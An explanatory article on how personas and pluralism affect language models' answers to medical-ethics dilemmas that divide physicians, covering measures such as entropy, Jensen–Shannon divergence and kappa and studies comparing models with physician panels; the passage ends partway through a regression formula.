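# Sociodemographic personas and the reliability of language models in ethical decisions where experts disagree

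## What is an ethical decision on which experts disagree, and what is a persona?

Experts disagree on some ethical decisions because several considerations matter and no agreed rule ranks them. Many of the best-studied examples come from medicine. Patients and clinicians now put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Researchers have begun to study whether a model gives one answer or a range of views, and whether it can answer from a point of view other than its default one. A common way to ask for another point of view is the sociodemographic persona, an instruction that a model answer as a person with stated social characteristics, such as age, gender, race, education, income, religion or politics. Only a comparison with real people who have those characteristics can show whether the model's answers resemble theirs.

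### A psychiatric emergency

A psychiatrist in an emergency department must either discharge a patient or place them under an involuntary hold, which keeps them in hospital against their will for a limited time. Suppose the patient told a sister that afternoon about a plan to take an overdose, but now denies having meant it, speaks lucidly and wants to go home. These details are illustrative, but the choice is one of 50 clinical dilemmas on which *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with physicians.

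They label each option by its effect on four values. Holding the patient promotes beneficence, the duty to act in the patient's best interest, and nonmaleficence, the duty to avoid foreseeable harm. It violates autonomy, the patient's right to decide about their own care, and justice, the fair distribution of benefits, risks and resources, so these two values count in favour of discharge. Justice is the least obvious of the four here, but a hold might, for example, take the last psychiatric bed when another patient is asking for one.

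The four values make up principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Each principle is a prima facie obligation, which binds a doctor unless another obligation outweighs it in the case at hand. The approach deliberately leaves the principles unranked, because a fixed ranking would give results that few clinicians would accept. If autonomy always came first, the psychiatrist would have to discharge every patient capable of refusing care, however likely the patient was to die that night. Always putting the prevention of harm first would justify detaining almost anyone who had ever mentioned suicide, even when the risk was slight. Clinicians instead weigh the principles afresh in each case, and principlism does not specify how much each one should count.

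In *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026) report that no widely accepted guideline standardises the decision to hospitalise a patient involuntarily, and that some psychiatrists put safety ahead of autonomy while others put the patient's rights first. They sent written emergency cases to psychiatrists and trainees at eight US academic departments, and 246 people gave usable answers. In the two cases with clear answers, every respondent admitted the patient who needed admission, and all but one discharged the patient who did not. On the five hard cases that counted towards the score, the average respondent admitted 48% of the patients, and individuals ranged from admitting nobody to admitting everybody. Since the respondents agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, widespread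 incompetence probably does not explain their disagreement on the hard ones.

### Where the disagreement comes from

When one psychiatrist would admit a patient and another would discharge them, the two may disagree about the facts or about how much weight each value deserves, or their judgments may simply vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose, as a simplification, that a psychiatrist holds a patient whenever the chance of serious harm after discharge exceeds a threshold, which represents how much risk would justify taking away someone's liberty. Two psychiatrists with the same 10% threshold will decide differently if one estimates this patient's risk at 5% and the other at 15%. Two who agree that the risk is 10% will decide differently if one has a threshold of 5% and the other 20%. A single psychiatrist with a 10% threshold, whose estimate drifts between 9% and 11% from one shift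 to the next, will sometimes contradict their own earlier decision.

Beliefs about the facts affect decisions in practice. *Psychiatrists' Attitudes Toward Involuntary Hospitalization* (Luchins, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 432 Illinois psychiatrists and found that they were more likely to commit a patient when the vignette described a higher risk. Psychiatrists who judge the same patient's risk differently would therefore be expected to decide differently, even with identical values. Experience affects how they judge that risk. *Beyond Patient Characteristics* (Aluh, Aigbogun and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on involuntary admission, describes how a clinician who has witnessed a patient's suicide may become more willing to commit the next suicidal patient. It also describes "defensive psychiatry", in which psychiatrists make decisions to limit their own legal liability.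 That motive is hard to classify here because it is neither a belief about the patient nor a weight on any of the four principles.

In the same US survey, Lavie and colleagues used a short scale to measure one value, paternalism, which is roughly a readiness to put the doctor's judgment above the patient's wishes. Among attending psychiatrists, who have finished their training, higher paternalism was correlated with more admissions (0.26). So was the more factual belief that hospitalisation benefits patients (0.32). Neither correlation was significant among trainees. Squaring the correlations shows that paternalism accounts for about 7% of the variation between attendings and the belief about benefit for about 10%, which leaves most of their disagreement unexplained.

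Researchers have studied inconsistency within one person much less. The only sign of it in the survey involves a sixth hard case. Lavie and colleagues left that case out of the score, partly because people who answered it twice in earlier testing matched their own first answer less often.

Of these sources, only a difference in weights is an instance of value pluralism, which holds that several irreducible values can support different and equally defensible decisions. If two psychiatrists estimate a risk from the same evidence at 5% and 15%, at least one has misjudged it, and better evidence could in principle settle the matter. If one psychiatrist gives two answers to an unchanged case, at least one answer is a slip. But two psychiatrists can agree on every fact, apply their priorities consistently and still reach different decisions without either being mistaken. The distinction matters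 for language models because any of these sources can produce the same split vote. A model that copied a 60–40 split would copy the misjudged risks and the slips along with the real differences in priority.

Chandak and colleagues tried to exclude factual disputes from their dilemmas. Their criteria required that the conflict come from values rather than evidence, that both options be legally defensible, and that no accepted guideline settle the question. Physicians then reviewed 110 candidate cases and rejected 60, often because the decision depended on clinical evidence or because the patient's capacity to decide already resolved it.

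The screening has limits. Readers of the same vignette may infer different levels of risk from it. Each of the 25 physicians on the panel answered each case once, so the data cannot show how much of a split would remain if they answered again. The value labels are also open to dispute. When eight physicians independently judged which options promote or violate which values, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a value was relevant to the case at all.

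### What a persona is, and what it assumes

A persona prompt for the psychiatric case might read as follows:

> You are a 58-year-old woman from a small town. You left school at 18, earn less than $30,000 a year, attend church every week and vote conservative. Would you keep this patient in hospital or discharge them?

The baseline is an unconditioned model, which receives the same question without a persona or stated values. A role instruction falls somewhere between a persona and this baseline. Chandak and colleagues opened one version of their prompt with "You are an experienced physician", which assigns a profession but does not specify age, income, religion or politics.

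Anyone who uses a persona to represent a group assumes that group membership predicts judgment. This means assuming that the groups differ on the question, that the model has learned how they differ, and that the differences between groups are large enough, compared with the differences within each group, for the label to help predict a member's judgment.

In a study of US psychiatrists' decisions on involuntary holds, Lavie and colleagues found no significant difference in admissions by gender, by race and ethnicity, or by age. Attendings who worked in inpatient settings admitted considerably more often than those who did not (a difference of 0.94 standard deviations), and admissions also differed by region. A persona made up of age, gender and race would therefore have left out the characteristics that predicted the decision. However, the study could easily have missed modest demographic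 differences, because three-quarters of the sample were under 40 and the analysis put all non-White and Hispanic respondents into one group.

Demographics do predict answers in a survey of Lithuanian physicians, *Confronting Patients’ Refusal to Undergo Treatment* (2025). Women were more likely than men to treat without consent in every vignette, although the difference was statistically significant only in the two surgical ones. Senior physicians were also more likely to do so. Whether a demographic label is informative therefore depends on the question and the population, and a researcher has to check each time. Both surveys concern doctors, while most persona experiments concern the general public, on opinion surveys, text rating and moral dilemmas, so a pattern in one group need not hold in the other.

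In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that demographic labels are useful for defining a population and auditing how well a model represents it, but do not explain why any individual holds a belief. Views within a group can also vary widely. An alternative is to describe the decision-maker's values directly. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) use the term "decision-maker attribute" for a tendency, such as fairness or risk aversion, that guides a person's choices and is distinct from their demographics.

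A demographic detail can also describe the patient rather than the person judging the case. The prompt "You are a 58-year-old woman; should this patient stay in hospital?" has the model judge a fixed case as that woman would, whereas "The patient is a 58-year-old woman" changes the case. If the persona shifts the model's recommendation, that may be what the researcher wanted, provided that women of 58 do judge the case that way. If the patient's details shift it, the cause may be a real clinical difference, since age can affect risk, or it may be discrimination. Research on involuntary hospitalisation has mostly examined the patient's characteristics, as Lavie and colleagues point out, so a finding that "demographics affect commitment decisions" usually refers to the patient's demographics, not the decision-maker's.

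### Three things pluralism could require of a model

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three properties that people tend to treat as one when they ask for a model that respects diverse views.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if a single response sets out all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. In the psychiatric case, the response would give the arguments for the hold and for discharge, and leave out options that no competent psychiatrist defends. It is difficult to decide how wide the window should be. If it is too wide, the response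 gives a fringe view the same standing as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by stating how much support each answer has. Chandak and colleagues use a looser test, in which a response gets credit for discussing the values on both sides even if it then firmly recommends the hold. A patient might reasonably feel that such a response leaves only one option.

Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. A steerable model should recommend discharge, or at least argue from liberty, when told to give the most weight to the patient's liberty, and lean towards the hold when told to give the most weight to preventing harm. This requirement is harder to state for a demographic persona. Sorensen and colleagues observe that an ethical framework may leave only one faithful answer to a dilemma, whereas members of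 a population may still disagree. If 55% of conservative women in their fifties would hold the patient, neither "hold" nor "discharge" is the faithful answer for the woman in the sample prompt, and a model that always answers "hold" treats the view of a slight majority as a trait of the whole group. Sorensen and colleagues warn that models may flatten differences in this way when the attributes used for steering are too broad.

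Distributional pluralism concerns many answers rather than one. For a question *x* and each possible answer *y*, the model's probability of giving *y* should match the share of a reference population that gives it:

P(model answers *y* | *x*) ≈ P(a member of the population answers *y* | *x*)

Under proportional matching, if 60 psychiatrists in 100 would hold the patient, the model should recommend the hold in about 60 of 100 fresh conversations. Chandak and colleagues use this standard to compare the near-uniform answers of individual models with the divided answers of the physicians in their study. The standard requires a reference group of people whose recorded judgments serve as the comparison. The choice of group can change whether a model meets the standard, because emergency psychiatrists, all physicians and the general public may well split differently. Proportional matching also reproduces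 harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it could give two identical patients opposite advice by chance. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they recommend proportional matching chiefly for simulating or studying a population.

A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. It might set out both sides of the psychiatric case in every response but always recommend the hold, even when told to put liberty first.

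### Repeatability, robustness and fidelity

"Reliable" can also mean three different things. Repeatability is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Robustness is how often its answer stays the same after changes that should not matter, such as rewording the case or reordering the options. Fidelity is how closely a model with a persona matches the recorded judgments of the people the persona describes.

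Suppose that, with the sample persona, a model recommends the hold ten times out of ten, but switches to discharge ten times out of ten when the prompt lists discharge first. The model is repeatable but not robust. If it recommends the hold under every wording and ordering, while most women who fit the description would discharge the patient, it is repeatable and robust but unfaithful. Conversely, a model might match the group's recorded judgments under the one wording that a researcher happened to try, but not under the next.

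Wu and Bodhwani caution that when a model changes its answer to match a new persona, this shows only that it responds to the label. The new answer may come from a stereotype and may not represent the group accurately.

More repeatability is not always better. A model that matches a population split 60–40 will give the same recommendation in two separate conversations only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). That is correct for a model meant to simulate the population, but it would be alarming in one that advises patients. More robustness is not always better either, because a model that never changed its answer would pass any rewording test. To control for this, Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the value-laden sentences in each case and also reversed their meaning, so that a patient who had wanted a treatment now refused it. A robust model should keep its recommendation under the paraphrases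 and become more likely to change it under the reversal.

Repeatability and robustness are easy to measure because they require only the model and a set of prompts. Measuring fidelity also requires answers from enough people in each group. A panel of 25 physicians can show that doctors disagree about a case, but it is far too small to establish what conservative women in their fifties who practise psychiatry would recommend.

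## How is a divided panel compared with a model's answers?

Most benchmarks for language models have an answer key. When people disagree about an item, researchers often take the majority answer as the key and count how often the model matches it. On a question that divides experts, this discards the information that matters, which is how they split. In an invented case, 25 physicians consider the psychiatric patient, and 14 vote for the hold and 11 for discharge. A model that recommends the hold ten times out of ten scores 100% against the majority, as it would if the physicians had unanimously chosen the hold. If two of the 14 changed their minds, the majority would favour discharge and the same ten answers would score zero.

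Majority scoring can also penalise a model that gets the split exactly right. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They built an "oracle" that always predicts the exact proportion of people who chose each label. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and the standard measure counts that gap as error. On sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. In the invented case, an oracle would give the hold 56%, and it could reduce its error only by moving towards 100%, away from the physicians' actual split.

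The alternative is to compare the panel's full split with the model's answers. Researchers have borrowed measures for this from information theory, text labelling, survey experiments and clinical reliability studies, but each measure leaves something out.

### Entropy: how divided are the answers?

Decision entropy measures how evenly answers divide between the options. If option *k* receives a share *p*ₖ of the answers, the entropy in bits is

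H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The invented panel's entropy is −(0.56 log₂ 0.56 + 0.44 log₂ 0.44), or about 0.99 bits, just short of the 1-bit maximum for two options. The model's entropy is 0. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) subtracts the model's entropy from the panel's for each of 24 pairs and takes the median. A positive median means the model is typically more certain than the people. In the invented example, the difference is about 0.99 bits.

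Entropy rises steeply as a vote moves away from unanimity, then flattens out as it nears an even split. A 22–3 vote gives 0.53 bits, an 18–7 vote 0.86, and a 14–11 vote 0.99. The physician panel that Chandak and colleagues recruited had a median entropy of 0.855 bits over the 50 dilemmas, which corresponds to an 18–7 vote rather than a near-even division. A model that departs from its usual answer once in ten tries has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

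Entropy does not depend on which option is ahead. A model that recommended discharge 56% of the time would have the same entropy as the panel but favor the opposite option. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, make this point about variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which behaves much like entropy when there are two options. If 20% of people call a post hateful and a model predicts 80%, the model matches the variance but gets the majority opinion wrong.

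Another comparison is whether a model is less certain on the items that divide people more. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tests this by correlating human and model entropies across texts. However, correlation doesn't measure whether the overall levels match. In one example from Ni and colleagues, 40% of people choose a label on one item and 50% on another, while the model predicts 10% and 20%. The variances are perfectly correlated, although the model underestimates the disagreement on both items.

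### Jensen–Shannon divergence: how far apart are the two splits?

To compare the splits themselves, many studies use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M) = Σ P(*y*) log₂(P(*y*)/M(*y*)). In the invented case, the panel P is (0.56, 0.44), the model Q is (1, 0) and their average M is (0.78, 0.22). The panel's divergence from the average is 0.17 bits and the model's is 0.36, so the JSD is about 0.27 bits. The JSD uses the average because the direct divergence of the panel from the model, KL(P‖Q), is infinite when some physicians chose discharge and the model never did.

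With base-2 logarithms, the JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Against a 14–11 panel, however, the highest possible JSD is 0.36, from a model that always recommends discharge, so 0.27 is a larger error than it would seem on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the base of the logarithm and whether they report the divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. The 0.27 becomes 0.18 with natural logarithms and 0.52 as a base-2 distance. Chandak and colleagues use the JSD to compare value profiles, the relative weights on the four principles that best explain a decision-maker's choices, so a small divergence in their work does not mean that two decision-makers voted alike.

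Total variation distance is easier to interpret because it is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to reproduce the panel's vote. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the panel's shares and the model's, which is 0.44, or 44% of answers, in the invented case. The table compares five invented models with the same 14–11 panel.

| Model's behaviour | Usual answer matches majority? | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | JSD (bits) |
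|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds | Yes | 0 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Always discharges | No | 0 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Tosses a coin | Tie | 1 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Holds 44% of the time | No | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Holds 56% of the time | Yes | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The model that holds 44% of the time disagrees with the panel's majority more often than not, yet both distance measures place it much closer to the panel than the model that always holds. That ranking is more appropriate for judging a model meant to simulate a panel than one meant to give advice.

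A small distance can also hide a missing view. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70–20–10 across three answers and a model that predicts 70–30–0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. They therefore recommend a separate check for rare but credible answers.

### Earth Mover's Distance: what if the answers have an order?

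Many persona experiments use rating scales rather than two options. The JSD treats the points of a scale as unrelated categories. If every physician rates a hold 5 out of 5 for appropriateness, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers 1 both have a JSD of 1, the maximum.

The Earth Mover's Distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, takes the order into account. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compute it for a scale with K points by adding up the gaps between the cumulative shares:

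EMD(p, q) = Σₖ |(p₁ + … + pₖ) − (q₁ + … + qₖ)|, for k = 1 to K − 1

They convert the earth mover's distance (EMD) into a similarity score, s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1), which is 1 when the two distributions match exactly and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale. The model that answers 4 scores 0.75 and the model that answers 1 scores 0.

Comparing averages would miss differences in how the ratings are spread. If everyone in one group chooses the midpoint of a five-point scale, and another group splits evenly between the two ends, both groups have a mean of 3. The cumulative shares at the first four points are 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the first group and 0.5 at all four points for the second. The four gaps of 0.5 add up to a distance of 2, which gives a similarity score of 0.5. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a real example, a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness.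 The means were identical, but the men's ratings clustered around the middle of the scale while the women's ranged from one end to the other. The distance between the two groups is 1, which gives a similarity score of 0.75.

Occhipinti and colleagues point out that this score favors spread-out predictions. Against the group split between the two ends of the scale, a model that picks all five ratings equally often scores 0.8 without having learned anything about the group, while a model that always answers 3 scores 0.5. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's most likely rating is the group's most common one, which does not depend on spread. The formula also gives every step on the scale equal weight, so moving from "not offensive" to "slightly offensive" counts the same as moving from "offensive" to "very offensive", though raters may not use the scale that way.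 *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a competition on predicting human disagreement, uses the Earth Mover's Distance only for its ordered scales. With two options, the measure reduces to total variation.

### Kappa and alpha: how much do the experts agree beyond chance?

Before comparing a model with a panel, it helps to know how far the panel's members agree with one another. Raw agreement overstates this, because two people who vote at random between two options will match half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance. As Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set it out, it compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

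κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Twenty-five physicians form 300 pairs. In the 14–11 vote, 91 pairs agree on the hold and 55 on discharge, so 49% of pairs agree. In a second invented case, all 25 choose discharge, which brings average agreement over the two cases to 74.3%. The hold received 14 of the 50 votes, or 28%, so two votes drawn at random would match with probability 0.28² + 0.72², or about 59.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.743 − 0.597)/(1 − 0.597), or 0.36. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less than that.

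Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the same votes it is 0.38. It differs slightly from kappa because alpha uses the actual number of ratings to calculate chance agreement, while kappa treats that number as infinite (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*). Alpha is useful in practice because it can handle missing ratings and can count ratings that are close on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement. Chandak and colleagues found an alpha of 0.527 for the value labels on their dilemmas, which are ordered (violates, neutral, promotes) and came from either two or three raters.

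Fleiss' kappa for the 25 physicians' recommendations was 0.244. If the votes divided about equally between "option 1" and "option 2" overall, chance agreement would be 50% and two physicians would have agreed on roughly 62% of the dilemmas. The researchers selected dilemmas on which reasonable physicians could differ, so the low kappa is evidence that the selection worked, though it doesn't explain why the physicians disagreed. In most clinical research, a kappa this low would be a problem because the aim is to remove differences between raters.

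Kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, using Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the animals were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18, because they passed nearly every dog and would often have agreed by chance. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77. A panel can therefore look more divided than it is when most cases get the same answer, and comparing kappas from different sets of cases is risky.

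### The average marginal component effect: what influences the choice?

Some experiments vary the features of a case at random and ask how each feature changes the decision. The average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014, is the standard summary. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes from a reference level to another and the remaining features stay fixed. In symbols, with *a* standing for the other features:

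AMCE = average over *a* of [P(chosen | new level, *a*) − P(chosen | reference level, *a*)]

If physicians would hold 60% of patients who live alone and 45% of otherwise identical patients who live with family, the AMCE of living alone is 0.15. The measure runs from −1 to 1. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* to dilemmas in which a self-driving car must spare one group of characters or another. They calculate nine effects, including those of age, gender and social status, and compare two sets of answers by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their lists of effects. This distance does not show how the difference is spread across the effects. A gap of 0.1 on all nine gives a distance of 0.3, and so does a gap of 0.3 on just one.

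The AMCE is an average over people that combines the direction and strength of their preferences. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) warns that its sign can therefore differ from the majority's preference. Suppose two psychiatrists are 5 percentage points less likely to hold a patient who lives alone, and a third is 40 points more likely. The AMCE is +0.10, although two of the three lean the other way. A model could have the same AMCE without resembling any of the three psychiatrists.

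Two groups can also show the same effect but different levels of support. One group of physicians might hold 80% of patients who live alone and 60% of the rest, while another holds 40% and 20%. The AMCE is 0.20 in both groups. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation, marginal means are the preferred measure for comparing subgroups. A marginal mean is the average rate of choice at a given level of a feature. For patients living alone, the two groups' marginal means would be 80% and 40%.

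### Matching totals and random answers

Any of these comparisons can mislead if the researcher pools the cases first. For example, a panel might vote 14–11 for option A on each of 25 dilemmas, while a model always chooses A on 14 of them and always chooses B on the other 11. Both choose A 56% of the time overall, so the pooled JSD is 0. But the model doesn't reproduce the panel's division on any of the dilemmas, and the JSD averaged across them is 0.31. Pooling groups of people can mislead in the same way. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option, and a model reverses the two percentages. The overall shares match, but the total variation distance between the model and the people is 0.6 in each group.

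A model can also match a divided panel by answering erratically. The coin toss in the table has a JSD of only 0.003 bits from the 14–11 vote, although it involves no weighing of ethical considerations. On a case where the panel is unanimous, its JSD would rise to 0.31, so including cases with clear answers helps expose erratic models. Repeating questions unchanged also helps. When Chandak and colleagues did this with three models, about 3% of answers differed from the model's own majority answer. A constant 3% rate of random slips would by itself produce an entropy of 0.19 bits, without any difference in values.

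Human votes also contain noise. To reduce the influence of careless labels, Ni and colleagues built their high-disagreement test sets from items on which at least two people dissented from the majority, although two people can also mislabel an item. A panel's vote is also only an estimate of what the wider profession would say. If 14 of 25 physicians favour the hold, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such physicians who would choose it is about 37% to 73%, even if the 25 were a random sample. Models that recommended the hold 45% and 65% of the time would both be compatible with that vote.

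## Do models give one answer where physicians are divided?

In Chandak and colleagues' study of 50 clinical dilemmas, most models gave the same recommendation nearly every time they were asked about a case, while physicians' votes typically split about 18 to 7. This is the most direct evidence on the question because the researchers collected repeated answers from a dozen models and votes from a panel of physicians on the same cases. They call the cases and the method for analysing them ValuePrism. The first version of the study, which appeared in May 2026 as *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, had a panel of 20 physicians. The current version has 25, and a few results changed with the panel.

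### How the researchers built the cases

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. For each one, the researchers gave it a published ethics case and the two principles that conflict in it, and asked it to recast the conflict in new circumstances, with two options and a reason why the decision could not wait. Software threw out any draft too similar to a case already in the set. GPT-5.2 then reviewed each remaining draft for clinical plausibility, ethical tension, style and balance, revised it once, and labelled each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of the four principles. This produced 287 cases, but physicians had time to review only 110. One physician could edit or reject a case, and a second, who did not know what the first had changed, then approved or rejected it.

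One of the surviving cases concerns a baby born at 25 weeks, on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She may survive with serious disability, but it is too early to tell how serious. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are out of proportion to the benefit. The doctor must either place a new central line and continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. State law and hospital policy permit both options.

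GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and labels and was also one of the models tested, so it might share assumptions with them. OpenAI also paid for part of the research, which is a potential conflict of interest. Physicians edited the text of 24 of the 50 cases and changed the labels in 18, which reduced GPT-5.2's influence but did not remove it. GPT-5.2's priorities were further from the physicians' than any other model's, so writing the drafts gave it no obvious advantage.

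### Ten answers from each model, one from each physician

In January 2026 the researchers gave every case ten times to each of twelve models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2, GLM 4.6, Ernie 4.5 VL and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1.0, so the answers could vary. Newer models have come out since.

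The 25 physicians disagreed substantially (kappa 0.244, median entropy 0.855 bits), but some cases divided them much more than others. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. In the other 26, at least 18 physicians chose the same option.

Eleven of the twelve models had a median entropy of zero, meaning that each model's answers were all identical on at least half of the cases. Ten answers per case are enough to show that the models were not answering in proportion to the physicians' votes. A model that did so on a case with an 18–7 vote would give nine or ten matching answers only about 18% of the time. Among ten models that the researchers later retested, the median model gave nine or ten matching answers on 80% of the cases. However, ten answers are too few to detect occasional departures, since a model that departs from its usual answer one time in twenty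 would still give ten identical answers on 60% of tries.

The models did waver on a minority of cases, which the median does not show, and their mean entropy across all cases was about 0.21 bits. The average correlation between a model's entropy and the panel's was −0.005, so the wavering was not concentrated on the cases that divided the physicians, where it might have served as a rough warning that a question was contested. Because most of the models' entropies were zero, there was little variation to correlate, and a weak link in a single model could have gone unnoticed. Still, an average this close to zero makes a general link unlikely.

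The prompt told the models to recommend one option clearly even if both were problematic, which might have forced them to choose. Chandak and colleagues therefore removed that instruction and retested ten of the models, leaving them free to decline. About 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two options, and the median share of cases with near-perfect agreement fell only from 80% to 77%. However, the prompt still listed exactly two options, and the cases were designed to rule out delay. In a hospital, a doctor might first ask the patient more questions, call a colleague or negotiate a compromise.

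The researchers' paraphrase test on three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) suggests that the particular wording of a case had only a small effect on their answers. On average, fewer than 9% of answers departed from a model's usual one at any level of paraphrase, compared with 3% when nothing changed. Reversing the meaning of the value-laden phrases raised the figure to 23%. The models therefore responded more to changes in values than to changes in wording, but most answers stayed the same even after a reversal. Some of this stability is reasonable, since one reversed phrase need not outweigh everything else in a case.

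The order of the options may matter too. The researchers randomised the order of the two options for each physician, but for the models they randomised it only once, when they built the case. A model that always picked the first option would therefore have looked consistent on every case.

Rewording has a larger effect when it changes what the question is about. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave 44 cases about patient autonomy to five physicians and three older models. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to the emergency department, and the girl needs non-urgent surgery for a broken elbow. Gemini 1.5 answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed, because the operation was in the girl's interest. It answered no when the question was reworded to mention consent and authority, because her guardians had to agree.

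These cases also show that models can agree with one another and still be wrong when there is a fairly clear answer. The five physicians largely agreed with one another (kappa 0.77), as did the three models (0.73), but the models matched the physicians' majority on only 22 to 27 of the 44 cases. After Mugu and colleagues reworked the prompts, the matches rose to between 38 and 40. They adjusted the prompts using the same 44 cases on which they measured the improvement, so some of it might not carry over to new cases.

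Models are also less consistent on some other kinds of medical judgement. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four hospital decisions to six models, five times each. One was whether to transfuse a heart-failure patient whose haemoglobin had just dipped below the usual threshold. Five of the six models changed their recommendation at least once on at least one decision, and some split their five answers three to two. These decisions depend more on uncertain evidence and competing medical risks than on conflicting principles. The models were also older and ran at their default settings, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the inconsistency.

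### What the models write before they decide

The models' explanations are much less one-sided than their recommendations. Chandak and colleagues used another model to tag each sentence of a response with any of the four principles it discussed. Their coverage score is the fraction of the principles supporting each option that a response mentions, averaged over the options. In the psychiatric case, a response that discussed beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy but not justice would cover all the principles supporting the hold and half of those supporting discharge, for a score of 0.75. The average score across all models was 0.86.

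A single sentence is enough to earn credit for a principle, so the researchers also calculated an emphasis score that accounts for how much of the response each principle gets. The average score was 0.61. The researchers suggest that models may spend more of the response on the values behind the option they choose. That is plausible, but the score averages over both options, so it cannot by itself show which option got more space.

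The coverage figure may be somewhat too high. Two reviewers checked more than 1,100 sentences and judged the tags justified in about 86% of them. The errors included tags on routine follow-up plans and plain clinical facts. The reviewers did not check for principles that the tagging had missed, which would make the figure too low.

### Working out priorities from choices

A decision-maker that keeps choosing the option that promotes autonomy, even at the expense of other principles, probably gives autonomy a lot of weight. ValuePrism turns this idea into a regression. It codes each label as +1 for promotes, 0 for neutral and −1 for violates. Subtracting the second option's numbers from the first's gives the case's value-difference vector, which has one entry between −2 and 2 for each principle. In every case at least two entries have opposite signs, so either choice is worse than the other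 on at least one principle.

In the psychiatric case, the hold scores +1 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −1 for autonomy and justice. Suppose, to complete the example, that discharge promotes autonomy, violates nonmaleficence and is neutral on the other two. The vector for the hold over discharge is then:

Δ = (autonomy −2, beneficence +1, nonmaleficence +2, justice −1)

The regression treats the log-odds of choosing the hold as a weighted sum of these entries, where *p* is the share of answers that favour it:

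log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *w*_A Δ_A + *w*_B Δ_B + *w*_N Δ_N + *w*_J Δ_J

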